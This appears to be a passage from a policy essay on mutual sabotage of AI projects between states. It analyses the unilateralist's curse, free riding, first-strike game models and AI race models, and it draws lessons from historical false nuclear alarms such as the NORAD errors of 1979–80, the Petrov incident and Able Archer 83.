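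Rival states would struggle to reason this way, because another state's inaction is hard to interpret. That state may have seen no threat, but it may also lack the means to attack, hope that another state will, or have already carried out covert sabotage that nobody has noticed. Sharing evidence is difficult too, since a government might exaggerate a threat so that another state takes the risk of attacking. A vote among capable states would also be a problem, because the owner of the suspect project would probably be one of the voters.

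The formula for P still holds among rivals, whatever they want, because it needs only a probability of error for each state and the freedom to act alone. But V* is no longer the same for every state. An attack that helps one state may harm the rest, so some attacks that are bad for the group will not be mistakes for the attacker. The model leaves these attacks out, so it understates the danger. The assumption of common values fits better when states fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists this fear as a motive for sabotage, alongside fear of a rival's strategic advantage.

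Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that the curse can do some good where other forces already make people too reluctant to act. Fear of retaliation may be such a force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". But it adds that either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. The curse implies that an attack becomes more likely as more states are able to act, but not that there will be too many attacks overall.

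The same problem applies to building AI. If several states could start an intelligence recursion, the one most confident of controlling the result might well go first. The threat of sabotage gives the other states a veto, which is a point in favor of MAIM. But Bostrom and colleagues find the reverse problem wherever each party holds a veto, because the most pessimistic party can block a good initiative. A single government that misjudged an AI project could stop it even if the project would benefit everyone.

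In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks ordinary institutions often keep the problem manageable. He doubts that a single city would start a global geoengineering project over the world's objections, because governments usually settle such matters through long negotiations. He thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. Sabotage of AI projects seems to fit these categories too, because states have no settled procedure for deciding when it is justified.

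### Leaving the attack to someone else

Free riding could offset some of the curse. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyzes a game in which one player can benefit everyone by making a sacrifice, so each player would prefer that somebody else do it. If they all wait, nobody gets the benefit.

Suppose all N states can see that a real breakout is under way. Stopping it gives each state a benefit b, but any state that acts loses c. In the symmetric equilibrium, each state waits with the same probability h, and none can do better by changing its own choice. Acting yields b − c, while waiting yields b unless all the others also wait, which happens with probability h^(N−1). Setting the two expected payoffs equal gives h = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), so the chance that nobody acts is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

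If c is a quarter of b, a state on its own would always act. The chance that no state acts is about 6 percent with two states, 12.5 percent with three and 18 percent with five. In this model, adding capable states makes a real breakout more likely to succeed, the opposite of the result for independent sensors.

Experiments support only part of the theory. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals in larger groups volunteered less often, as predicted. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, while the theory predicted that it would rise. Random variation in people's choices could explain the difference, since a large group is likely to include someone who acts even when their calculation favors waiting. Similar variation among governments would make a response to a real breakout more likely, but it would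 also produce needless attacks.

Some people also like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave all but one member of each group a $10 bonus and let any of them pay a little to help the one who had missed out. Between 15 and 36 percent volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the conditions. When helping cost $1, the share was 22 percent if donors stayed anonymous and 36 percent if the experimenters named them. The share was lower when helping cost $4. These results are weak evidence of how eager states would be to act, because a government deciding whether to attack a nuclear power has far more to lose and a covert saboteur does not want recognition.

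The balance between the two effects probably depends most on how much a state loses by acting. If a state that carries out covert sabotage loses only 2 percent of what the sabotage protects, the chance that five states each leave a visible breakout for another to stop is below 1 percent. Free riding is therefore weakest on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, where a false alarm is also most likely to set off an attack. It is stronger for open strikes on a nuclear power, where every state may hold back even when the warning is correct. Free riding also offers little protection against a false alarm that reaches only one state, because that state may believe that no other has seen the danger.

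### Who else could attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects "states" in general to disable threatening projects, although it focuses mainly on superpowers. The war with Iran has since shown that a country far behind in AI can disable datacenters. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline months after they were hit.

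In response, the UAE is redesigning a 5-gigawatt AI project, one of the largest outside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that Iran had named the site as a target. The new plan replaces a single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites.

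These attacks are good evidence that a state can strike datacenters, but they tell us little about MAIM. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprinted CNN article, describes Iran's strategy as using economic pain to counter military might, and Iran also attacked refineries and tourist attractions. Nothing suggests that it feared an AI breakout. It was already at war, and the neighbors it struck had no nuclear weapons. Datacenters in the United States or China would be much harder to reach by drone, though distance matters less for a cyberattack.

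A weaker AI power could have strong reasons to sabotage the leaders. It has little hope of winning the race, so it gives up little by delaying both front-runners, and it has few advanced datacenters to lose if they retaliate in kind. Russia, for example, also has nuclear weapons, which would make a military response dangerous. But while Russia can still steal the leaders' models, sabotage could destroy the systems it hopes to copy. Its arsenal may also make it less afraid of a rival's lead, unless it expects superintelligence to defeat that arsenal.

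Allies of the leading state might also sabotage its compute, since they too would suffer if it lost control of its AI. But they can raise concerns privately and may get better information in return, so sabotage would be a strange first choice for them.

### Provoking a clash between two others

A third state might want its rivals to attack each other. During the Cold War, strategists worried about "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. No such war occurred, but Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* argues that cyberattacks and AI-generated fakes have made one easier to start.

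The article describes a 2016 case in which a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defense minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons. Israel's defense ministry denied the report, and nothing further happened. The case shows that a crude fake can provoke a public threat from a senior official, but not that it can provoke an attack.

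A third state could plant documents for the United States to find, suggesting that a Chinese laboratory had begun an intelligence recursion. It could also sabotage one country and frame the other. The Modern War Institute's article describes an attacker that strikes both states and convinces each that the other was responsible.

The 5 percent chance calculated earlier is too low if someone is deliberately deceiving governments, because the calculation treats errors as random. A deceiver can design evidence to cross a particular government's threshold and can choose the government most likely to believe it. If five states are able to attack, the deceiver needs to fool only one of them. The deceiver could also send the same forgery through several channels, so that analysts mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

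A clash could also start without any such plan. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that wars among lesser states can make crises between great powers more likely, even far from the original fighting, by eroding trust and creating untested commitments. Its example is Azerbaijan's 2023 military operation, which came while Russia was occupied in Ukraine and led Armenia to turn toward Western security partners. A regional war that disabled an American company's datacenters could similarly make officials in Washington more suspicious of the next unexplained failure at home.

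A would-be provoker cannot control how far the two larger powers will escalate, and it would probably suffer from the economic damage even if no missile reached its territory. If either victim discovered the deception, both might turn on it. These risks may explain why nobody tried to start a nuclear war this way. They would deter a state less if it expected to cause only a few months of mutual cyber sabotage, even if that expectation proved wrong.

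## Models of mutual fear and striking first

A state that can sabotage its rivals must assume they can sabotage it too. It may then attack only because it expects to be attacked, and two governments that would both prefer peace could end up attacking each other.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the mutual fear of attack in nuclear war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked whether two rational players could fall victim to this fear even if both understood their predicament. He described a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear adds to the other's. One government thinks the other might strike, the other worries that this fear will lead the first to strike, and a small initial probability of attack grows into a larger one.

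### How much fear makes an attack worthwhile

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to attack the other's AI compute, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10 each | A −10, B 4 |
| A attacks | A 4, B −10 | −5 each |

If A is sure that B will wait, it should wait too, because 10 is better than 4. If A is sure that B will attack, it should also attack, because −5 is better than −10. Both waiting and both attacking are therefore stable outcomes, although each state prefers the first.

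Let q be the probability that B attacks, as A sees it. Waiting gives A an average of 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q, and attacking gives it 4(1 − q) − 5q = 4 − 9q. Attacking is better once q exceeds 6/11, or about 55 percent. If the payoff from striking a waiting rival rises from 4 to 8, this threshold falls to 2/7, or about 29 percent. Both states still prefer peace, but each now needs much less evidence before it attacks.

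In general, the threshold is d/(d + s), where d is how much better peace is than striking a waiting rival, and s is how much a state saves by striking when its rival attacks anyway. In the example, s is 5 and d falls from 6 to 2. A bleaker view of the future lowers the threshold just as a larger gain from striking does. If A expects to fall behind in AI and values continued peace at only 6, its threshold is 29 percent, even though striking first is still worth only 4. A state with a preventive motive will therefore strike with less fear of an imminent attack.

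Ellsberg (1960) called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. He assumed that a state that strikes always gets its first-strike payoff, even if its enemy was also planning to strike. Under that assumption, the thresholds in the example would be 30 and 10 percent instead of 55 and 29. The lower figures suit an attack that disarms the enemy better than they suit AI sabotage, because disabling B's datacenters would not stop B's cyber command from attacking A's.

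### Why a secure second strike calms both sides

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1959) questioned the belief, common in the 1950s, that deterrence followed automatically once both superpowers had nuclear weapons. Ellsberg's calculation shows why that belief could be wrong. If American forces were very vulnerable to surprise attack, the Soviet Union would gain a great deal by striking first, and its critical risk would be low. A Soviet attack could then look rational even in response to the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces.

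Ellsberg therefore favored weapons, such as missiles on submarines, that could survive an attack without adding much to America's own ability to strike first. If the Soviet Union would do no better by striking first than by striking second, its critical risk would be 100 percent, and it would prefer to wait even if it were certain of an American attack.

He contrasted these weapons with a proposal to put unprotected missiles at fixed sites in Europe. The missiles would make an American first strike more damaging, but few of them would survive a Soviet one. Both sides would have a lower critical risk, and the Soviet Union would have more reason to expect an attack. Adding weapons can therefore make a state less safe.

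### How a little hostility can spread

Governments do not know exactly how their rivals value peace and war. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) modeled two players who each decide whether to acquire new weapons, knowing their own inclination to arm but not the other's. Nearly all players prefer that neither arms, but would arm if they expected the other to. A few hostile players always arm. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is for both players always to arm, however peaceful most players are. Players who are almost hostile arm because they fear the hostile ones, slightly more peaceful players arm because they fear both, and so on until everyone arms.

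The same process can occur in the attack game. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 percent of governments would attack whatever they expected their rivals to do. For the rest, attacking a rival that waits is worth between 8 and 10, with every value equally likely, and each government knows only its own value. Governments with a value above about 9.7 attack because they fear the hostile 5 percent, which raises the chance of attack to 17.5 percent. Governments with a value above about 8.9 then attack as well, which raises the chance to 55 percent, and at that point every government prefers to attack.

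If the values range from 0 to 10 instead, far fewer governments are close to attacking. The multiplier then raises the chance of attack from 5 percent to about 11 percent, where it can settle. How far fear spreads depends on both how many governments are hostile and how tempting ordinary governments find a first strike.

Baliga and Sjöström found that if hostile players are rare enough, letting the players exchange free, non-binding messages creates an equilibrium in which an arms race is very unlikely. This supports keeping diplomatic channels open, although talks cannot guarantee that outcome, since each side can ignore what the other says.

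Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other when conflict causes small losses and moving first brings a large advantage, and discourages it otherwise. In the attack game, if each state lost 20 instead of 5 when both attacked, a state that expected an attack would do better to absorb it than to strike. Mutual fear is therefore more likely to lead states into cyber sabotage that causes small losses than into missile strikes between nuclear powers.

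### When each side expects the other to make mistakes

A state can reasonably fear a rival that has no hostile plans, because the rival might act on a false alarm. Suppose A and B both have sensors that warn of an attack, with the same 90 percent hit rate and 5 percent false-alarm rate as before, and striking a waiting rival is worth 8. At the start of a crisis, A thinks there is a 2 percent chance that B will attack. One alarm raises this to 27 percent, just below the 29 percent threshold, so A waits.

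Now suppose A learns that B's warning system is unreliable, which adds a 1 percent chance that B will attack by mistake. A's starting probability of an attack by B is then about 3 percent. An alarm raises it to 36 percent, which is now enough to make A attack.

B's officials can work this out too. They know that A's sensor gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, so they must put the chance that A will attack at about 7 percent instead of 2. If B's sensor now gives an alarm, the chance of an attack is 57 percent, and B will also act on it. Although neither state wants a conflict any more than before, the chance that at least one of them attacks by mistake has risen from about 1 percent to almost 10 percent.

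If striking a waiting rival were worth only 4, the threshold would be 55 percent and A would never have started this spiral. But if both states already attacked on any alarm, each would still face a 57 percent chance of attack after an alarm, which is above the threshold, so both would keep doing so. Such a spiral is therefore easier to prevent than to end. Ellsberg similarly suggested that mutual fear of surprise attack matters most when both sides' critical risks are low. A state might also gain by convincing its rival that the state's warning system is reliable, but states usually want to keep such systems secret.

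### Recent models of the AI race

Most of the new formal work on AI is about whether rivals will race, and it leaves out sabotage. It is still relevant because the value of waiting depends on what a rival will do with the extra time.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models preemption as deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI) before a rival does, rather than attacking the rival. The first of two states to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe and it wins most of a prize V; otherwise both states suffer a catastrophic loss D. A state that holds back suffers the same loss if its rival's system is unsafe, so D cancels out of the choice between leading and following. If the loser's share of the prize is S, a state deploys when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

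Suppose, as an invented example, that π is one half, I is 1, D is 100 and S is zero. A state would then deploy for any prize above 2, although only a prize above 102 would justify the risk of ruin. The paper calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". It argues that fear of retaliation, which discourages a nuclear first strike, does not restrain states in the AGI race, because the winner would dominate the loser completely.

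The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy with the same risk. If both might wait, waiting makes ruin less likely, and the size of D matters again. The model also treats the two states as identical. Its result weakens if the loser can expect a share of the prize, and disappears if the split is equal. A penalty that fell only on the state that deployed would also discourage deployment. The paper considers a financial bond, but a credible threat of sabotage might work similarly, which is a point in favor of MAIM. Better monitoring has mixed effects in the paper. Proof that a rival is far behind lets the leader slow down, but proof that a rival is close to deployment may cause a last-minute rush.

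*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by letting rivals watch and respond to each other. Two firms choose how fast to advance while AI safety improves at a fixed rate, and a shared disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and if it is high, restraint is the only equilibrium. Greater danger does discourage racing in this model, because a firm that pauses can expect its rival, which also wants to avoid disaster, to slow down too.

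Restraint is harder to sustain in this model when firms can hide new capabilities before deploying them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, poor visibility would encourage racing even if neither country could attack the other. If they could sabotage each other, poor visibility would also give a country that thought it was behind a reason to attack on suspicion.

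Whether states could stop altogether is the subject of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence, which is completely safe in the model, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Four situations can result:

- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause.
- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to, much as in the attack game above.
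- In "Subversion", the leader pauses but the laggard races to overtake it.

A mutual pause serves both states' interests if they think losing control of AI would be sufficiently worse than losing the race. States are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, which is worrying if the United States and China are only months apart. Doubts about whether anyone can build superintelligence make a pause more attractive, because neither state can be confident of winning.

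Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium currently seems limited. They cite expert statements and opinion polls to argue that fear of losing control is growing, but these are weak evidence of what leaders believe. Their 15 percent figure is also only an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. Sabotage would probably make "Subversion" less stable, since a leading state that had paused could attack the laggard instead of letting it catch up.

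Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure rivals who might otherwise attack to stop it from gaining dominance. One method is costly signaling, such as making public promises that would damage the country's reputation if it broke them. But the gains from dominance might be so large that an aggressive government would feign restraint until it was strong enough to break its word. American voters might not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest therefore also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival. Some of these depend on technology that does not yet exist.

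The attack game illustrates how much modest reassurance could help. If a state that gains 4 from striking first values continued peace at 6, raising that value to 8 would lift its threshold from 29 to 44 percent. The reassurance need not be permanent, because rivals may expect to catch up. The paper's analysis is theoretical and cannot show which promises Chinese or Russian leaders would believe.

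### How sabotage differs from a nuclear first strike

A country can usually survive the loss of a datacenter. Suppose a state gets 2 if it waits and is sabotaged, 1 if both states sabotage each other, and 8 if it strikes a waiting rival. Waiting is now better however likely the rival is to attack, because destroying the rival's datacenters does nothing to protect one's own. Fear of sabotage is therefore a weak reason to strike first. Fear that the rival will achieve a breakout is a stronger reason, as is fear that sabotage is the start of a larger war.

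*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building large datacenters in remote areas to help keep sabotage survivable, by analogy with the nuclear principle of sparing cities. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, notes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that putting likely targets near civilians can make threats of retaliation more believable, because an attack would seem more likely to escalate. Building in a remote area could therefore make an attack less harmful but more likely.

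States can also sabotage each other repeatedly. If attacking a waiting rival were worth 12, a state would gain 2 by doing it once, compared with the 10 it gets when both wait. But if the rival responded with lasting mutual sabotage, the state would get −5 instead of 10 in every later round. That prospect should restrain most governments, provided the victim can tell who attacked it. But a single attack made in error could start the same cycle of retaliation.

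A state that has secretly gained access to a rival's systems may lose that access if it waits, since the rival could discover it. Missiles on a hidden submarine are less likely to be lost this way. Suppose striking a waiting rival is worth 8. If the risk of losing access reduces the value of waiting in peace by 1.5, the threshold for attack falls from 29 percent to 9 percent. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that physical security could improve quickly as the stakes rise, and that better surveillance might make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If officials expect this, they may feel they have to act while they still can. A state with several independent ways in would feel less pressure, because it would still have others if it lost one.

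A state whose AI project has been disabled can still retaliate with its armed forces. Mueller thinks that American nuclear and conventional forces may do much to deter large attacks on the country's AI infrastructure, and that much the same is true of China's forces. A threat to respond only against the attacker's AI projects would be weaker, because a state that was losing the race might accept damage to its own projects if it could stop the leader. Threats of harsher punishment are hard to believe when the attack is small or its origin is unclear. A secure second strike therefore protects AI projects much less from covert sabotage than from missiles.

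### Why preventive war may be unlikely

The case for a preventive attack is strongest if the loser of the AI race would be defenseless. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile missiles and hidden weapons at almost the same time. The attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A cyberattack on the command system would probably disable it only temporarily, and the defender could respond to the danger by using decoys or isolating its systems more thoroughly.

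Fearon argues that nuclear weapons protect even North Korea from invasion, despite its tiny economy. If he is right, a nuclear power could lose the AI race without losing its independence, so it would have little reason to risk a war to avoid losing the race. This argument applies less to states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, is also skeptical. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), she contrasts the idea that superintelligence would allow a disarming strike with Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception. If AI helps states hide their weapons as much as it helps rivals find them, nuclear deterrence could survive. She adds that it is hard to threaten a rival over a capability nobody can yet describe, or to find reliable signs that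 the rival is about to achieve it.

This vagueness makes a preventive attack harder to justify, but also makes it harder for a government to prove that its project is harmless. Lonergan does accept that threats to a rival's datacenters, chips and power supply might influence the rival's decisions.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses doubt that nuclear powers would go to war over activity that looks harmless. But it warns that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. Secret cyberattacks could add to the danger. If a government entered a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its systems, both sides might expect to win.

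Mueller thinks China's leaders may prefer to let the United States develop AGI first and then copy it, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. He also writes that there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, and that leaders tend to avoid large risks when they recognize them. This is consistent with the models of mutual fear, in which every attack is a deliberate choice, even when it is based on a false alarm. Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can do, and he advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential.

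These arguments apply mainly to open war between nuclear powers and are less reassuring about covert sabotage. Mueller considers it important to deter even small attacks, because a small conflict can grow into a large one.

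## The record of false nuclear alarms

Governments have received many false warnings of nuclear attack, and none has responded with a nuclear strike. The most complete records are American, because Congress investigated a series of false alarms in 1979 and 1980. They show how officers recognized the errors in time, but a state worried about a rival's AI project might not have the same means of checking.

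### How often the American system gave a warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described the US missile warning system for the Senate. Satellites looked for the heat of missile engines, and radars then tracked the missiles in flight. Some of the data went directly to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. NORAD analyzed the rest of the data and sent the results to the other three.

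When the data were ambiguous or suggested an attack, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference, a call in which they compared what they were seeing. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference, and crews took first steps to protect their aircraft. A missile attack conference would have included the president.

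| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Most of the routine conferences began because a sensor had picked up a harmless event, or because technicians had moved or adjusted a sensor and expected odd readings, so they were not false alarms in the usual sense. The 147 possible threats, nearly two a week, are a better measure. Only four alarms reached the next level. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the auditing arm of Congress, counted five because it included a repeat of the June 1980 alarm three days later.

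Two of the four serious alarms came from real objects. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, took a call about it at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 a Soviet training launch had possible paths that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that officers ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, when they determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

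The other two came from computers. NORAD's spokesmen thought that faulty equipment sent out false information only two or three times a year, although nobody had kept records before June 1980. This rare kind of error caused half of the serious alarms. Officers often dismissed odd sensor readings, but they had much less practice with a computer that displayed an attack no sensor had detected.

### The simulated attack of November 9, 1979

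On November 9, 1979, a test scenario that simulated a mass Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Newspapers reported that an employee had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the scenario was part of software for testing NORAD's computers and had somehow crossed into the regular display. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

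Soviet land-based missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and submarine-launched missiles would have taken less time. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, and according to the National Security Archive, the warning screens showed 1,400 missiles in total. Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, later wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

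Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could check the display against data they received directly from the sensors. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards a report in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that the officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation says that eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident that there was no attack. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

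Gates's memoir gives a more frightening account, in which Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard this from Brzezinski. The hour and the numbers would also fit the alarm of June 3, 1980, so the memoir may combine two events.

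NORAD spent $16 million moving its software testing to a separate site. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that parts of his message were inaccurate and unacceptable, and Moscow complained about the reply.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, says the count soon jumped to 200. The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment NORAD used to send messages to the other command posts. To show that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with 2s.

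Because submarine missiles could arrive so quickly, SAC acted before it knew whether the warning was true. In less than two minutes, it ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Brown explained in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that SAC had to do this after any warning, however improbable, because it no longer kept armed bombers in the air. The aircraft did not take off, and launching them on an attack would have required further orders from senior leaders.

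Duty officers at the four posts checked the alarm and had three reasons to doubt it: the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers on the displays followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at the four posts did not all match. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, a display might show two missiles, then none, then 200. Brown wrote that officers recognized the error within two or three minutes.

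It still took more than half an hour to end the alarm. The senior officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no danger. But that type of conference automatically triggered other precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

Engineers then installed software to catch the error if it happened again. On June 6, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the error recurred, the software failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD afterward changed the format of its test messages and added a display of what it was sending to the other posts. The chip had also caused a six-second alarm on May 28, which remained secret for decades. Brzezinski (1980) passed on a fact sheet describing a quicker, temporary remedy, a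 special telephone link that would let officers at the command centers confer and overrule false computer data until officials had reviewed the whole system.

A later GAO review found that false events still occurred even with better equipment. Brown was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead officers to ignore a real one. The senators asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that began while erroneous data kept coming in.

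### Petrov and the satellite alarm of September 26, 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet computer signaled that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, and then several more. Investigators later found that the software had misread signals in difficult lighting conditions. The alarm came at a bad time, when the United States was preparing to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe and NATO was organizing a military exercise (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

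American land-based missiles would have taken roughly half an hour to reach the Soviet Union. Soviet commanders had less time than that to confirm an attack, because they had no radars far enough forward to detect the missiles early.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite's visual image showed no launch. Petrov reported the alarm as false. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars detected nothing.

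In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concludes that the alarm in the Petrov incident had probably gone up the whole chain of command automatically, as others did with some regularity, and that Petrov's assessment came afterward. He finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting, and thinks it would probably have recognized the error without Petrov. His account conflicts with the popular version, in which Petrov saved the world, and with Petrov's later statement, repeated by the American advocacy group the Arms Control Association, that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow.

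According to Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to absorb an attack and then retaliate. The popular story includes the mistaken assumption, which most people share, that the Soviet Union planned to launch its missiles on warning, before any warhead landed, as the United States could. If top Soviet leaders believed an alarm, they could issue a "preliminary command", which switched on the channels for a launch order but launched nothing. The General Staff would then normally wait until it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

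The planners could wait because they expected enough weapons to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate while an attack was under way, but the procedure still depended on detecting explosions.

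Podvig's account relies largely on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews, because almost no Soviet documents about such incidents are available. It is persuasive about 1983, but it is less reassuring about the present because Russian doctrine has, since 2020, listed reliable data on a missile launch as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 25, 1995

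On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere, and a Russian radar near Olenegorsk detected it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) says the rocket's path closely resembled that of an American Trident submarine missile. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crew. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site.

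Petrov's argument about the size of the attack would not have helped here. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* explains that a single missile could have been the start of a larger attack if its warhead was meant to explode high above Russia and blind the radars. A submarine missile from those waters could also have arrived much sooner than one launched from the United States.

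Nobody is sure how far up the chain of command the alarm went. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for communicating with military leaders, during the incident. Podvig doubts this claim. No well-informed and disinterested source has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked the day after the launch. Even if he did use it, under the standard procedure he could have issued only the preliminary command, and no account suggests that he did.

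The rocket was flying toward the North Pole, so continued tracking would have made an attack on Russia look less and less likely. Norway changed its notification procedures afterward.

### Able Archer 83 and the search for signs of war

In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet leaders may have mistaken the exercise for preparations for a real attack, even though no machine malfunctioned.

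Soviet intelligence had been looking for such preparations since 1981. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's main objective not to miss them. The KGB gave its officers a list of indicators, and Able Archer matched some of them. According to the National Security Archive, the exercise used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and participants sometimes mistakenly called bomber flights nuclear "strikes".

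The Soviet military responded with more intelligence flights and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 still concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board disagreed in 1990, finding that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

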